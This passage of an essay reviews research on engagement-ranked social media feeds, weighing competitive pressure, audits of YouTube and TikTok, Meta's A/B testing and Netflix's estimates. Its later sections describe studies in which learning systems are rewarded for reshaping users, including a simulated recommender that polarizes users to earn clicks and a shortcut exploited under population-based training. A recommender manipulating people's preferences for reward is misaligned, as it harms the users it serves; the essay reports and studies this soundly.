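Owners may have less freedom than this suggests. The computer scientist Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, writes that social media companies' business models drive the decisions of the people who design feeds, and that the safest choices aren't always the most profitable. Suppose a company gives comments less weight in its ranking because they reward quarrels, and people then spend 5% less time on its app. Advertisers pay the company less, and a rival gains the lost time.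 If this happens often enough, only the companies that rank for engagement survive, whatever their managers would have preferred. Narayanan describes a real case of this pressure, in which TikTok's success pushed other platforms to base their feeds more on prediction and less on whom a user follows.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) generalizes from such pressures. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long. AI could weaken both this steering and this dependence by doing the work more cheaply. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose to companies that didn't, and anyone who resisted the pressure would eventually be replaced by someone who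 gave in. Companies that profited would then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making the trend harder to reverse. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or any executive wanting the outcome.

Feeds are a small part of the paper, which is about AI that replaces people across most of the economy and culture. It cites recommendation algorithms and A/B tests as an early case because they have already made content more addictive, and it notes that human creators cater to the algorithms' quirks. It presents no new data on feeds. Competition also doesn't always push in the direction the paper warns about. When Instagram moved its feed toward recommendations, Narayanan writes, a user outcry forced it to undo some of the changes.

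The market argument is also in tension with the idea that a few giant companies hold the power. A company with little competition has high performative power, but it can't claim that rivals would punish it for ranking differently. Fierce competition makes that claim more believable but leaves the company with less power to answer for.

Even fierce competition would not eliminate the influence itself. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which many companies pursue the same objective and divide the users evenly. As the number of companies grows, each one's performative power shrinks toward zero, because a change by any one of them reaches only a small share of users. But if they all use the same ranking, people behave as they would under a monopolist using that ranking. Each company fits its model to behavior that all the feeds together have produced, and has no reason to change. The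 companies would regain a monopolist's power to steer users only if they acted together.

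## The case that feeds have little influence of their own

The blind-power view and the company view disagree about who holds the power, but both assume that feeds influence people a great deal. Skeptics doubt this. They argue that most people see very little extreme material, that those who see a lot mostly went looking for it, and that people grew politically hostile for reasons that predate ranked feeds. On this account, if Ben watches angry political videos every night, the feed is giving him what he already wanted and would otherwise get from cable news or a web forum.

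The best-known statement of this position is *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in Nature by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024). They accept that algorithms shape what people see, but argue that nobody has established large algorithmic effects on attitudes and that audience demand explains more of who watches false and extreme content. The review covers only that kind of content, so its figures would not show a feed's influence if it kept half a country up late watching cooking videos.

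### Small shares of very large numbers

Much of the review compares large exposure figures with the total amount of content people see. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a number that newspapers repeated widely, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed. The 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the US in early 2023 drew a combined 776 million views, only 0.04% of the total. Fake news websites account for 0.1% of Americans' media diet when television is included, though Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

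Even these averages overstate what a typical person sees, because most exposure is concentrated among a few people. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research and a co-author of the review, said it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

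Other researchers disagree about how much the small shares matter. Scientific American described a "vigorous debate" among academics and cited a rival commentary in Nature arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

### Who follows YouTube's recommendations

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence for Rothschild's remark. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record what they watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them. The researchers sorted channels into types, including "extremist" and a milder "alternative" group that roughly matches what others call anti-woke.

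In the study, 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched one from an alternative channel. Extremist viewing was concentrated in 0.6% of participants, who accounted for 80% of the time spent on those channels. About half of all visits to videos of either type came from outside YouTube, for example from a link on another social network. Participants who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more of both types.

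Earlier writers had talked about "rabbit holes" without defining them. Chen and colleagues defined one by adding four conditions in turn.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
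| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The figure was one in ten thousand for visits, but 3% for people over about five months. YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States, and 3% of them would be 7.5 million people. That is a crude estimate, and seeing one such video is a long way from being converted by it. Still, the researchers call their figures a lower bound, partly because the extension did not capture viewing on phones.

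A harder problem is that the study treats a subscription as a sign of what the person already wanted. Its data come from 2020, the year after YouTube changed its recommender to reduce "borderline" content. If YouTube had recommended an extremist channel to Ben in 2017, and he had liked it and subscribed, the study would count him as a willing viewer in 2020. The 2018 survey has the same weakness, because its respondents had already been using YouTube for years. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and make no causal claim.

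### Bots that copy real viewers

To separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own choices, a researcher needs to know what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with automated accounts. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a US panel that recorded desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. Ninety-three of these people watched a lot of far-right content, and 32 watched mostly centrist content.

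For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, to give all four the same viewing history on YouTube. One bot then watched what the real person had watched next. The other three each followed a different rule for 60 more videos, choosing the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random sidebar suggestion or a random one from the home page.

On average, the three rule-following bots got videos that were less partisan than those of the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. The bots' recommendations did not become more extreme over time. A further experiment with mostly far-left viewers gave similar results.

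The researchers also had bots switch from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos nearly vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos. A few still appeared on the home page 90 videos later.

This is good evidence against the simplest story, in which anyone who lets YouTube keep playing drifts toward extremism. It is also evidence against Russell's version, at least for YouTube in early 2023, because a system that was making far-right viewers more predictable would presumably not offer them milder videos. But the real people had also been choosing from YouTube's recommendations, so the copying bot shows what they watched with the recommender's help, and the experiment has no comparison with people who used YouTube without one. The bots also had no tastes to change, so the experiment can show what YouTube offers a person who already likes far-right videos but not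 how the person came to like them.

The researchers add that they compressed months of viewing into two or three days. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations* (2026) identifies another gap. Google can observe what people read on news sites that use its services, and earlier audits of political bias left that signal out.

### Audits from 2026

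Newer audits give a more mixed picture. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, ran bots with no viewing history through the French news section of YouTube during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each bot started on a random video there and followed autoplay for four more. Over more than 12,000 sessions, the researchers counted 444,116 recommendations of videos by far-left political figures, 150,927 by far-right figures and 643 by centrist figures.

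Past choices can't explain that imbalance, because the bots had none, but supply might. If far-left politicians post hundreds of videos and centrists mostly appear on television, a neutral system would produce a similar imbalance, and the researchers say their design can't rule this out. The counts also warrant some caution, because the same paper reports only about 300,000 recommendations for all YouTube-native creators, a category that includes the politicians.

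The French result and the findings from the counterfactual bots can both be right, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues asked what recommendations add to an established viewer's habits, while Figeac and colleagues asked what a newcomer sees first.

TikTok is harder for the skeptics to explain, because users choose so little of what its main feed shows them. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created accounts that watched up to 400 videos from one party's supporters and then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Across 323 runs, the Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did. Videos attacking an account's own party made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts and 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

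Likes, comments, views and follower counts could not explain the gap. The accounts all behaved alike, so differences in how real Democrats and Republicans use TikTok can't explain it either. The starting videos might explain part of it, because eight of the twelve Democratic sources were office holders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators, and TikTok may treat the two audiences differently.

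Ibrahim and colleagues measured what the accounts saw, and they state that this does not show what anyone came to believe. The same limit applies to the reassuring audits, since the same videos can change one person's mind and leave another's unchanged. Testing for an effect on beliefs requires changing what people see and then questioning them. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports minimal shifts in opinion after people watched a handful of recommended videos, though the study did not measure the effects of years of exposure or the effects on unusually susceptible people.

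### What one person's feed leaves out

Every audit so far takes the available videos as given. If ten years of engagement ranking had taught creators that angry videos do better, all four of Hosseinmardi's bots would be choosing from an angrier catalog, and comparing the bots would not reveal the change. Budak and colleagues concede that social media could push news producers toward sensational or hyper-partisan content.

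*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) combines a year of YouTube histories with two surveys of 1,100 Americans, in August 2021 and August 2022. The surveys asked whether people would support groups that break the law or use violence for their side on issues such as abortion. Chandio and Nithyanand dropped people who had watched few videos, then compared 52 people whose support had risen sharply with 286 whose views had stayed about the same.

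The videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language. The channels it especially favored produced videos with 39.8% more angry language than the channels it watched lightly. The researchers then tested whether changes in what creators made tended to come before or after changes in what people watched. For the people who became more extreme, changes in production came first on three of six measures, including anger. The anger in what these people watched also predicted the anger in what creators later made, which would fit a loop between creators and their audience.

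This evidence is suggestive at best. The group is small, and the researchers report whichever time lag gave the strongest result for each measure, which makes chance findings more likely. They also found that the people who became more extreme watched less angry material as the year went on, which weakens the idea that anger was driving them. Most of the favored channels were news channels, including CNN and Fox, so a war or a court ruling could have influenced both creators and viewers. Even if the loop is real, it would partly fit the skeptics' case, since creators would be responding to demand.

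### Divisions older than feeds

Skeptics also argue that if the internet were the main cause of political polarization, polarization should have grown fastest among the people who use the internet most. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, combined eight existing measures into an index and found that between 1996 and 2016 polarization rose more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who use the internet more.

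The young could still have affected the old indirectly. Ana's grandmother may never open X, but the producers of her evening news and the politicians they interview do. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues accept that such spillovers would give the internet a larger role, but they argue that it would be the main cause only if the spillovers were very large compared with the direct effect.

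*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024) used 149 surveys to compare twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Someone who rates their own party 80 out of 100 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. In the United States the average gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. It grew more slowly in five other countries and shrank in six, including Germany, Sweden and Britain.

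People in all twelve countries went online, so the internet alone can't explain why their polarization trends diverged. Growth in polarization had a clear relationship with polarization among politicians, but not with growth in the share of people who get news online. The researchers treat all these correlations cautiously because they cover just twelve countries.

After 2000, the American gap widened by 0.93 points a year, up from 0.28 before, and ten of the twelve countries show an upward trend, as one would expect if the internet were to blame. But the estimates for most countries rest on only three to seven surveys, and only two of the twelve trends, the American rise and a German fall, are clearly different from zero.

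*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2022) gives the skeptics less support. It reports that most studies link digital media use to more polarization, and that the studies able to test cause and effect largely agree. Some studies found the opposite, including a Facebook experiment in which news from the other side made people feel less hostile.

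None of these long-run comparisons isolates the effect of ranking. They measure internet use or online news reading, so someone who read newspaper websites in 2003 counts as online even though no feed chose the articles. Social platforms adopted engagement ranking only in the 2010s, after much of the rise in American polarization had already happened. The trends are therefore strong evidence that something other than feeds began dividing Americans, but much weaker evidence about whether feeds later deepened the division.

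## How feeds came to direct so much attention

Engagement ranking may have spread too late to start America's political divisions, but it now selects most of what people see on the largest social apps. Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Those figures come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta, which owns both apps, does not hold a monopoly. Recommended short videos from strangers have mostly replaced friends' posts.

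On the blind-power view, feeds came to direct so much attention because testing and growing stores of data made them steadily better at keeping people engaged. But companies may also have increased the feeds' reach by buying popular apps, paying for computers and putting recommended video everywhere. If the blind-power view is right, better ranking should explain much of the growth in viewing time, and the feeds with the most users should be hard to displace.

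### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Instagram originally showed photographs from the accounts a user followed, and until 2016 it put the newest first. A chronological feed works well for someone who follows thirty people. Suppose instead that Ana follows 600 accounts that each post once a day. If she looks at 100 posts, she sees only those from the last four hours. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) argues that chronological feeds become unmanageable as networks grow, because users have only crude controls such as muting reposts. A ranked feed saves Ana from sorting through the 600 posts by choosing 100 for her.

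A feed that ranked friends' posts could show only what friends had posted. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, removed that limit by building its main feed from predicted interests. Its users spend more than 70% of their time on the app in that feed. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. Reels come entirely from accounts the user doesn't follow.

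Friends' original posts now make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's main feed, and 5% in Instagram's. Another count puts Facebook's figure at 25%, possibly because it includes posts that friends reshared. In the two years to early 2025, the share of time Americans spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

Shares can shift without anyone spending longer on an app, so claims about total time need separate evidence. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based app, in the third quarter of that year. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said that time on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, largely because of better recommendations. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson,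 2026) reports that time per Instagram user had reached a record by the following quarter, and that ranking changes had added more than 4% to Reels time in three months. Li credited part of that gain to a model that ranks sequences of Reels instead of judging each one separately. Meta has an interest in persuading investors that its spending on AI pays off, and it gave these figures without describing the tests behind them.

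### Fifty small gains

Meta makes most of these improvements through A/B tests. It tries a new version of the ranking policy on a random group of users. If they stay longer than another group using the current version, Meta gives the new version to everyone and starts the next test from there.

Because each test builds on the last winner, the gains multiply. If viewing time starts at $E_0$ and each launch raises it by a fraction $g$, then after $n$ launches it is

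$$E_n = E_0 (1+g)^n$$

If fifty launches each increase the time people spend in an app by 0.5%, the total increase is about 28%, since $1.005^{50} \approx 1.283$. Average use of an hour a day would rise to 77 minutes. No single launch would add more than about 23 seconds a day, which nobody would notice.

Real gains can be much smaller than 0.5%. Meta said in July 2026 that its largest single ranking release for Reels had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Fifty releases of that size would compound to only about 8%. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified at the antitrust trial that his business fights over hundredths of a percent. If each release added 0.01%, a 28% rise would take about 2,500 releases.

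The 0.15% figure also casts some doubt on Li's explanation of the double-digit growth. A 10% rise in sessions would take 64 releases, each as good as the best one ever. The two statements don't contradict each other, because Li's growth figure is for time, and the release may well have lengthened visits more than it increased their number. But causes other than ranking could still explain much of the growth.

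Tests that show a gain also tend to overstate it. Suppose a team tries 1,000 changes, 900 of which do nothing. Under the usual statistical threshold, 2.5% of the useless ones, or about 22, will look like improvements by luck. The team ships them along with the real improvements and counts their apparent gains too. A more reliable check is a holdout, in which a company keeps a small group of users on the old version for months and compares them with everyone else.

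Engineers may come to understand less about why changes work, since Meta now uses agents built on language models to help test them. But managers chose the metric that changes must raise, and they can reject a winning change they dislike, so this process differs from natural selection.

The tests also don't measure effects outside the chosen metric, such as a teenager's lost sleep, or effects that reach both groups equally, such as angrier videos from creators who have adapted to a new ranking. Some of these unmeasured harms later lead to lawsuits. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states in August over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health.

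### More users, more data

Testing would help any company that ran enough of it, but data may give the largest companies a further advantage. Lazar and colleagues describe a loop in which more users produce more behavioral data, the data improves the recommendations, and better recommendations attract more users. Because the loop favors larger companies, a few firms end up controlling the attention of billions of people. Lazar and colleagues argue that engagement ranking concentrates power in its owners as a side effect of how it learns.

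The strength of this loop depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. Suppose 2% of viewers comment on a video. After 10,000 views, a simple estimate of that rate will typically be off by about 0.14 percentage points, and after a million views by a tenth of that. A billion views would add almost nothing useful. For a popular video, a medium-sized platform can therefore predict nearly as well as a much larger one.

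With new videos, every platform starts with no record of how people respond. Hutchinson reports that almost 45% of the Reels Instagram recommends are less than a day old, up more than 11 percentage points in one quarter. A platform with two billion daily users can show a new video to several thousand likely viewers and learn within minutes how they respond, while a small rival might wait a week for the same information.

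Lazar and colleagues hope that language models will weaken the loop. A model that can read a post and understand a user's stated goals doesn't need millions of other people's clicks, so a small company, or even a person's own device, could do the ranking. Meta is also using language models, but it feeds them its own data. It reports that a large model it trains on recommendation data improves predictably as it grows. If that continues, language models could strengthen the loop for companies that already have the data. Lazar and colleagues expect a similar result if these systems develop only inside the big platforms.

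### What ranking adds on its own

The best published estimate of what personalized ranking contributes comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) modeled the choices of two million American subscribers among about 7,000 titles, then used the model to predict how much people would watch under other recommendation systems.

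| Recommendation system | Engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Netflix's method of about ten years ago | 96 |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | 88 |
| Random titles | 84 |

By these estimates, people would watch 84% as much if Netflix recommended titles at random. Personalizing the page with the old method adds eight percentage points over showing everyone the most popular titles, and a decade of further research adds four more. The current system also spreads viewing over a wider range of titles than either the old method or the popularity list does.

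The researchers split the effect of recommending a title into three parts, which an invented film can illustrate. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 average subscribers would watch it on a given day without a recommendation, and 3 would if Netflix recommended it to everyone. Among the people to whom Netflix actually recommends it, about 30 in 1,000 watch. Roughly 16 of those 30 would have watched anyway, because Netflix picked people who already liked that sort of film. Another 2 watch because any recommendation makes people slightly more likely to watch, and the remaining 12 because this one reached people it was especially likely to sway. The researchers attribute 51.3% of the gap in viewing between people who get the recommendation and the average subscriber to selection, 41.9% to targeting and 6.8% to mere exposure.

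That partly supports the skeptics. The system finds people already inclined to watch. It still influences many of them, but that doesn't mean their tastes changed.

These numbers come from a model, not directly from a randomized experiment. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that, once they account for what Netflix knows about a viewer, the remaining variation in what it shows is as good as random. They also ran a randomized experiment that raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories, and used it to check the model's predictions of which titles people switch between. The correlation was 0.86, which is good, but this check does not test the 4%, 12% and 16% figures themselves. Most of the researchers work for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it.

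Results from Netflix are hard to apply to TikTok or Instagram. Netflix subscribers can search for a film they have heard of or continue a half-finished series, and the model measures only whether someone watches a title on a given day, not for how long. People watching Reels have no series to return to, so bad ranking would probably reduce viewing more there. It is less doubtful that personalized recommendations increase consumption. Zielnicki and colleagues cite eight earlier studies, covering services such as Google News, YouTube and Spotify, that all found this effect.

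Facebook shows no advertisements to a small group of users, and they spend 7% more time there. By comparison, the 4% that ranking changes added to time spent on Reels in one quarter is large. Some of that time may have come from elsewhere in the app, however. When Meta gave Reels to only some users, they spent less time on Instagram's main feed than users without Reels, and slightly less on Stories, where posts vanish after a day.

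### Phones, purchases and money

The court gives six causes for the shift to recommended video, and better AI is only one of them. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and mobile data became fast and cheap enough for watching video anywhere. People moved their conversations to group chats and posted less in public. Their friend lists also went stale, filling up with people they had met once at a party. TikTok's arrival showed what a feed could do under these conditions.

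Several of these causes would have weakened the old feed even if ranking had never improved. An internal Instagram document warned that the app was running out of friends' posts to show. Recommended videos were able to fill that gap only because creators supplied millions of them.

Managers also decided how much of the screen the ranker would fill, a choice the ranking model couldn't make itself. Mosseri testified that Instagram added Reels to every tab of the app, including the main feed and people's profiles. Meta spent around \$4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend about \$4.5 billion in 2025. It also gave up advertising revenue, since Reels carries fewer ads, and TikTok estimated that the change would cost Meta 6% of its ad revenue in 2022. Meta's total capital spending reached \$31.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, though much of that pays for AI models and other products.

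Acquisitions only partly explain how feeds came to direct so much attention. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, when the app showed a simple feed of photos from accounts users followed, and WhatsApp in 2014. The purchases explain why Meta has Instagram's two billion daily users, but not why those people now spend their time on strangers' videos. The court considered only whether Meta holds a monopoly today, so its ruling doesn't settle how much of Instagram's growth Meta's ownership caused. The purchases also inflate Meta's total of 3.64 billion daily users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb*), which includes everyone who uses WhatsApp or Messenger just to send messages.

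Investment is hard to separate from the selection process, because companies invest where they have evidence that they can win attention. When YouTube went down for 90 minutes in 2018, time on Facebook rose by 7%. One executive called the effect "huge", and the episode helped convince Meta to put billions into video. Advertising on the resulting feeds paid for more computing. Investment therefore helps feeds grow, but the managers who directed it knew they were competing for people's time.

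### Attention that moved elsewhere

Facebook's scale did not protect its feed from TikTok. In 2018, when TikTok was new to the country, Facebook had more users, data and money than almost any other company. Young adults still cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread. By 2021, Meta estimated that Facebook users who had TikTok were spending 17–26% less time on Facebook than they otherwise would have.

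People also moved from TikTok to Facebook and Instagram when TikTok became unavailable. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match India's earlier usage, Facebook time was flat and Instagram time rose only about 25%. Meta launched Reels that same year, so part of Instagram's gain may come from the new product. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58–72% more than on earlier weekends, far more than the gain from any ranking improvement.

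John List, an economist whom Meta had hired as an expert witness, ran an experiment for the trial to test how attached people were to any one app. He paid randomly chosen participants \$4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram over four weeks, and they cut their use by about two-thirds. List then compared each app's share of the freed time with its usual share of their time. Among those who cut back on Instagram, TikTok received 2.7 times its usual share, YouTube 2.5 times, Facebook 2.4 times and Snapchat 2.1 times. No other app stood out.

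A single feed's hold on its users therefore looks weak, if \$4 an hour can loosen it this much. Ranked feeds as a group seem to hold people more firmly, since so much of the freed time went to other apps that recommend videos. "Accumulation" describes that group better than it describes Facebook or Instagram. TikTok's format drew attention from friends' posts, and Meta then rebuilt its own apps around that format to get the time back. So selection operates between companies as well as inside them, and a feed's design can spread even if the feed loses users.

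## Whether training can reward influence the system does not represent

A version of a feed might win an A/B test because it changes its users so that they engage more. The blind-power view depends on whether training or testing could favor a feed for that reason when no part of the software represents the change. Researchers have shown that this can happen in small artificial worlds, but it is harder to say how closely real feeds resemble them.

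### A prediction test with a shortcut

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied auto-induced shift, a change in the data a system receives caused by its own earlier outputs. A news feed can cause such a shift by changing what its readers want, or by driving some readers away and leaving those who are easier to predict. The shift can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

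Krueger and his co-authors call an incentive present if some behavior would raise the system's score. They call it revealed if the system would learn that behavior, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Suppose a news site could predict clicks better by boring its least predictable readers until they left, so that an incentive to bore them is present. If training checks only whether each forecast was right, the system never learns that driving those readers away improves its score, and the incentive stays hidden. A new training method might reveal the incentive, but the system could still fail to pursue it because it has not worked out how to bore the right readers.

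The paper's simplest test involves no readers. At every step, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. The first number has a variance (spread around the average) of $\sigma^2$, and the second has a variance of 1. If the program doesn't influence the numbers, its best prediction is zero for both. But it has a shortcut, because whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

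Predicting $c$ for a number with average zero and variance $v$ costs $v + c^2$ on average. Honest predictions therefore cost $\sigma^2 + 1$ per step. A program that always predicts just above 0.5 for the second number and zero for the first pays about

$$0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25$$

The shortcut pays whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, honest predictions cost 2 per step. A program that starts using the shortcut pays 2.25 on the first step, while the first number is still scattered, and 1.25 on every step after that. (The paper's introduction swaps the two targets, so that the first prediction calms the second number. The formula and the plotted results both have the second prediction calming the first number.)

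Ordinary training does not find the shortcut. After each step, it adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. For the second number, this adjustment is always toward zero on average. The benefit of moving away from zero comes one step later, as a smaller error on the other number, and the update cannot attribute it to the prediction that caused it.

Krueger and colleagues then added a second process, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1 and random noise has pushed one learner's second prediction up to 0.6. Its expected loss is 1.36, against 2 for the honest learners, so the process tends to copy it. Training pulls both copies back toward zero, but the next round of copying again favors learners whose second prediction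 is still above 0.5. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often ended up using the shortcut.

Each learner in this test consists of two numbers, its predictions, so it has nowhere to store a belief about the future or its own influence. The test therefore shows that training can reward influence that a system does not represent.

A further test shows that selection among learners isn't always necessary. A program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses it half a point now and earns it a whole point at the next step, but its training counts only the present reward, so it should always defect. In 10 of 30 runs, a simple learner with no copying between learners mostly cooperated anyway. It usually repeated its last move, so most of the cooperation in its records came just after earlier cooperation, when the reward was high. It then credited the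 present move with the reward for the previous one. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result, and without those conditions the program always defected.

A similar error could occur in feeds. If an app has shown Ana political posts every evening for months, its records show how she responds to politics after that exposure, not how she would have responded without it.

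### From two numbers to a news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page always made readers more interested in that topic. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. Copying the best learners made predictions accurate sooner but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up nearly the whole audience.

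Copying increased drift only when learners predicted more than 60% of choices correctly, and it reduced drift when they were less accurate. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulated readers, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it.

An A/B test resembles the copying step. If a new policy makes its test users more interested in video within a week, their extra viewing counts in its favor, but a change that takes a year will not show up in a one-week test.

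Companies may also hide the incentive without meaning to. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits one learner created went to the next. This removed most of the shortcut-taking in the two small tests but did not help in the news simulation. A company that reshuffles its users before each new test does something similar, because it evenly divides the users changed by the last test's winner between the new groups.

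### Polarizing users to get more clicks

Selection can find influence by chance, but a system that trains on long-run reward can find it more directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) traced how this could happen with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The path the designers want runs from a recommendation to a click to the reward. Another runs from tonight's recommendation to Ana's tastes tomorrow, then to tomorrow's clicks and reward.

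The diagram must represent tastes separately because the click record doesn't capture them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked the same three articles on student politics. One clicked out of interest in politics, the other because friends appeared in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but they will respond differently to an article about national politics.

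User tampering is learnable, in their terms, if the system can raise its expected reward by changing users' tastes. The system exploits tampering if its learned policy makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations never changed anyone's tastes. This definition sensibly avoids the question of intention, but it is too broad. It would also count a feed that learned to vary its posts because repetition bores people.

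They then simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The five simulated users ranged from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Whenever the feed showed left- or right-wing users a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click posts from their own side, up to 75%.

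Suppose each opposing post raises a user's chance of clicking a post from their own side by a tenth of its current value. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts would get less than one click in total, but they would raise the user's chance of clicking a left-wing post to the 75% limit. The other 23 recommendations could then all be left-wing, which would bring the total to about 18 clicks.

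The feed learned a strategy much like this. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run finding out what they liked and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts. It then switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users who had not appeared in training. The centrist was an exception because the simulation's rules gave the feed no way to polarize that user.

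A much simpler policy, which recommended posts at random for ten steps and then stuck to the user's favorite source, earned about as many clicks. About three of those ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarized its users, by accident. The similar number of clicks therefore may not show that tampering gains little.

The result depends heavily on the rule that opposing posts make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research about social media, but the Facebook experiment with news from the other side found the opposite. With the opposite rule, the same training might have produced a strategy that calmed people down or made them less interested in politics.

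### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

One remedy would be to score recommendations against the tastes a user had at the start. But a cooking fan who took up politics independently would keep getting cooking videos. In the paper Russell cited to the Senate, Carroll and colleagues tried to separate the changes a recommender causes from those that would happen anyway.

They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of simulated users, each covering ten choices. From the lists a user had seen and the items the user had picked, the network learned to estimate the user's current preferences, and from those to predict how preferences would change under a ranking policy that no one had deployed yet. They then compared the predicted preferences with two reference points they were willing to treat as safe. One was the user's starting preferences, and the other was the preferences the user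 would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

In the table below, a higher number means that the items users chose better matched the preferences named at the top of the column. The results come from simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew.

| Ranking policy | Preferences users ended up with | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
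| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things they would not have wanted before. The penalty, which weights both reference points equally with engagement, mostly fixed this. It also reduced the long-horizon policy's engagement by about 30%, a loss that would matter to a company.

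Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that the long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They placed most users in one region of possible tastes and made choices less random in other regions, so that moving people there would increase the policy's reward. The simulation assumes Russell's argument about predictability, so it can't count as evidence that real people work this way.

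The penalty also needs a good model of users. The unpenalized long-horizon policy's total score across the three columns was 8.91 under the researchers' learned model, but 6.33 under the true preferences. The learned model still ranked the policies in the right order, but it overrated the worst one. Real users would be harder to model than simulated ones.

### Feedback loops without foresight

The short-term policy in the table also moved users away from where they started, though less far. Feedback loops can do this even when a system is designed only to show people what they like now.

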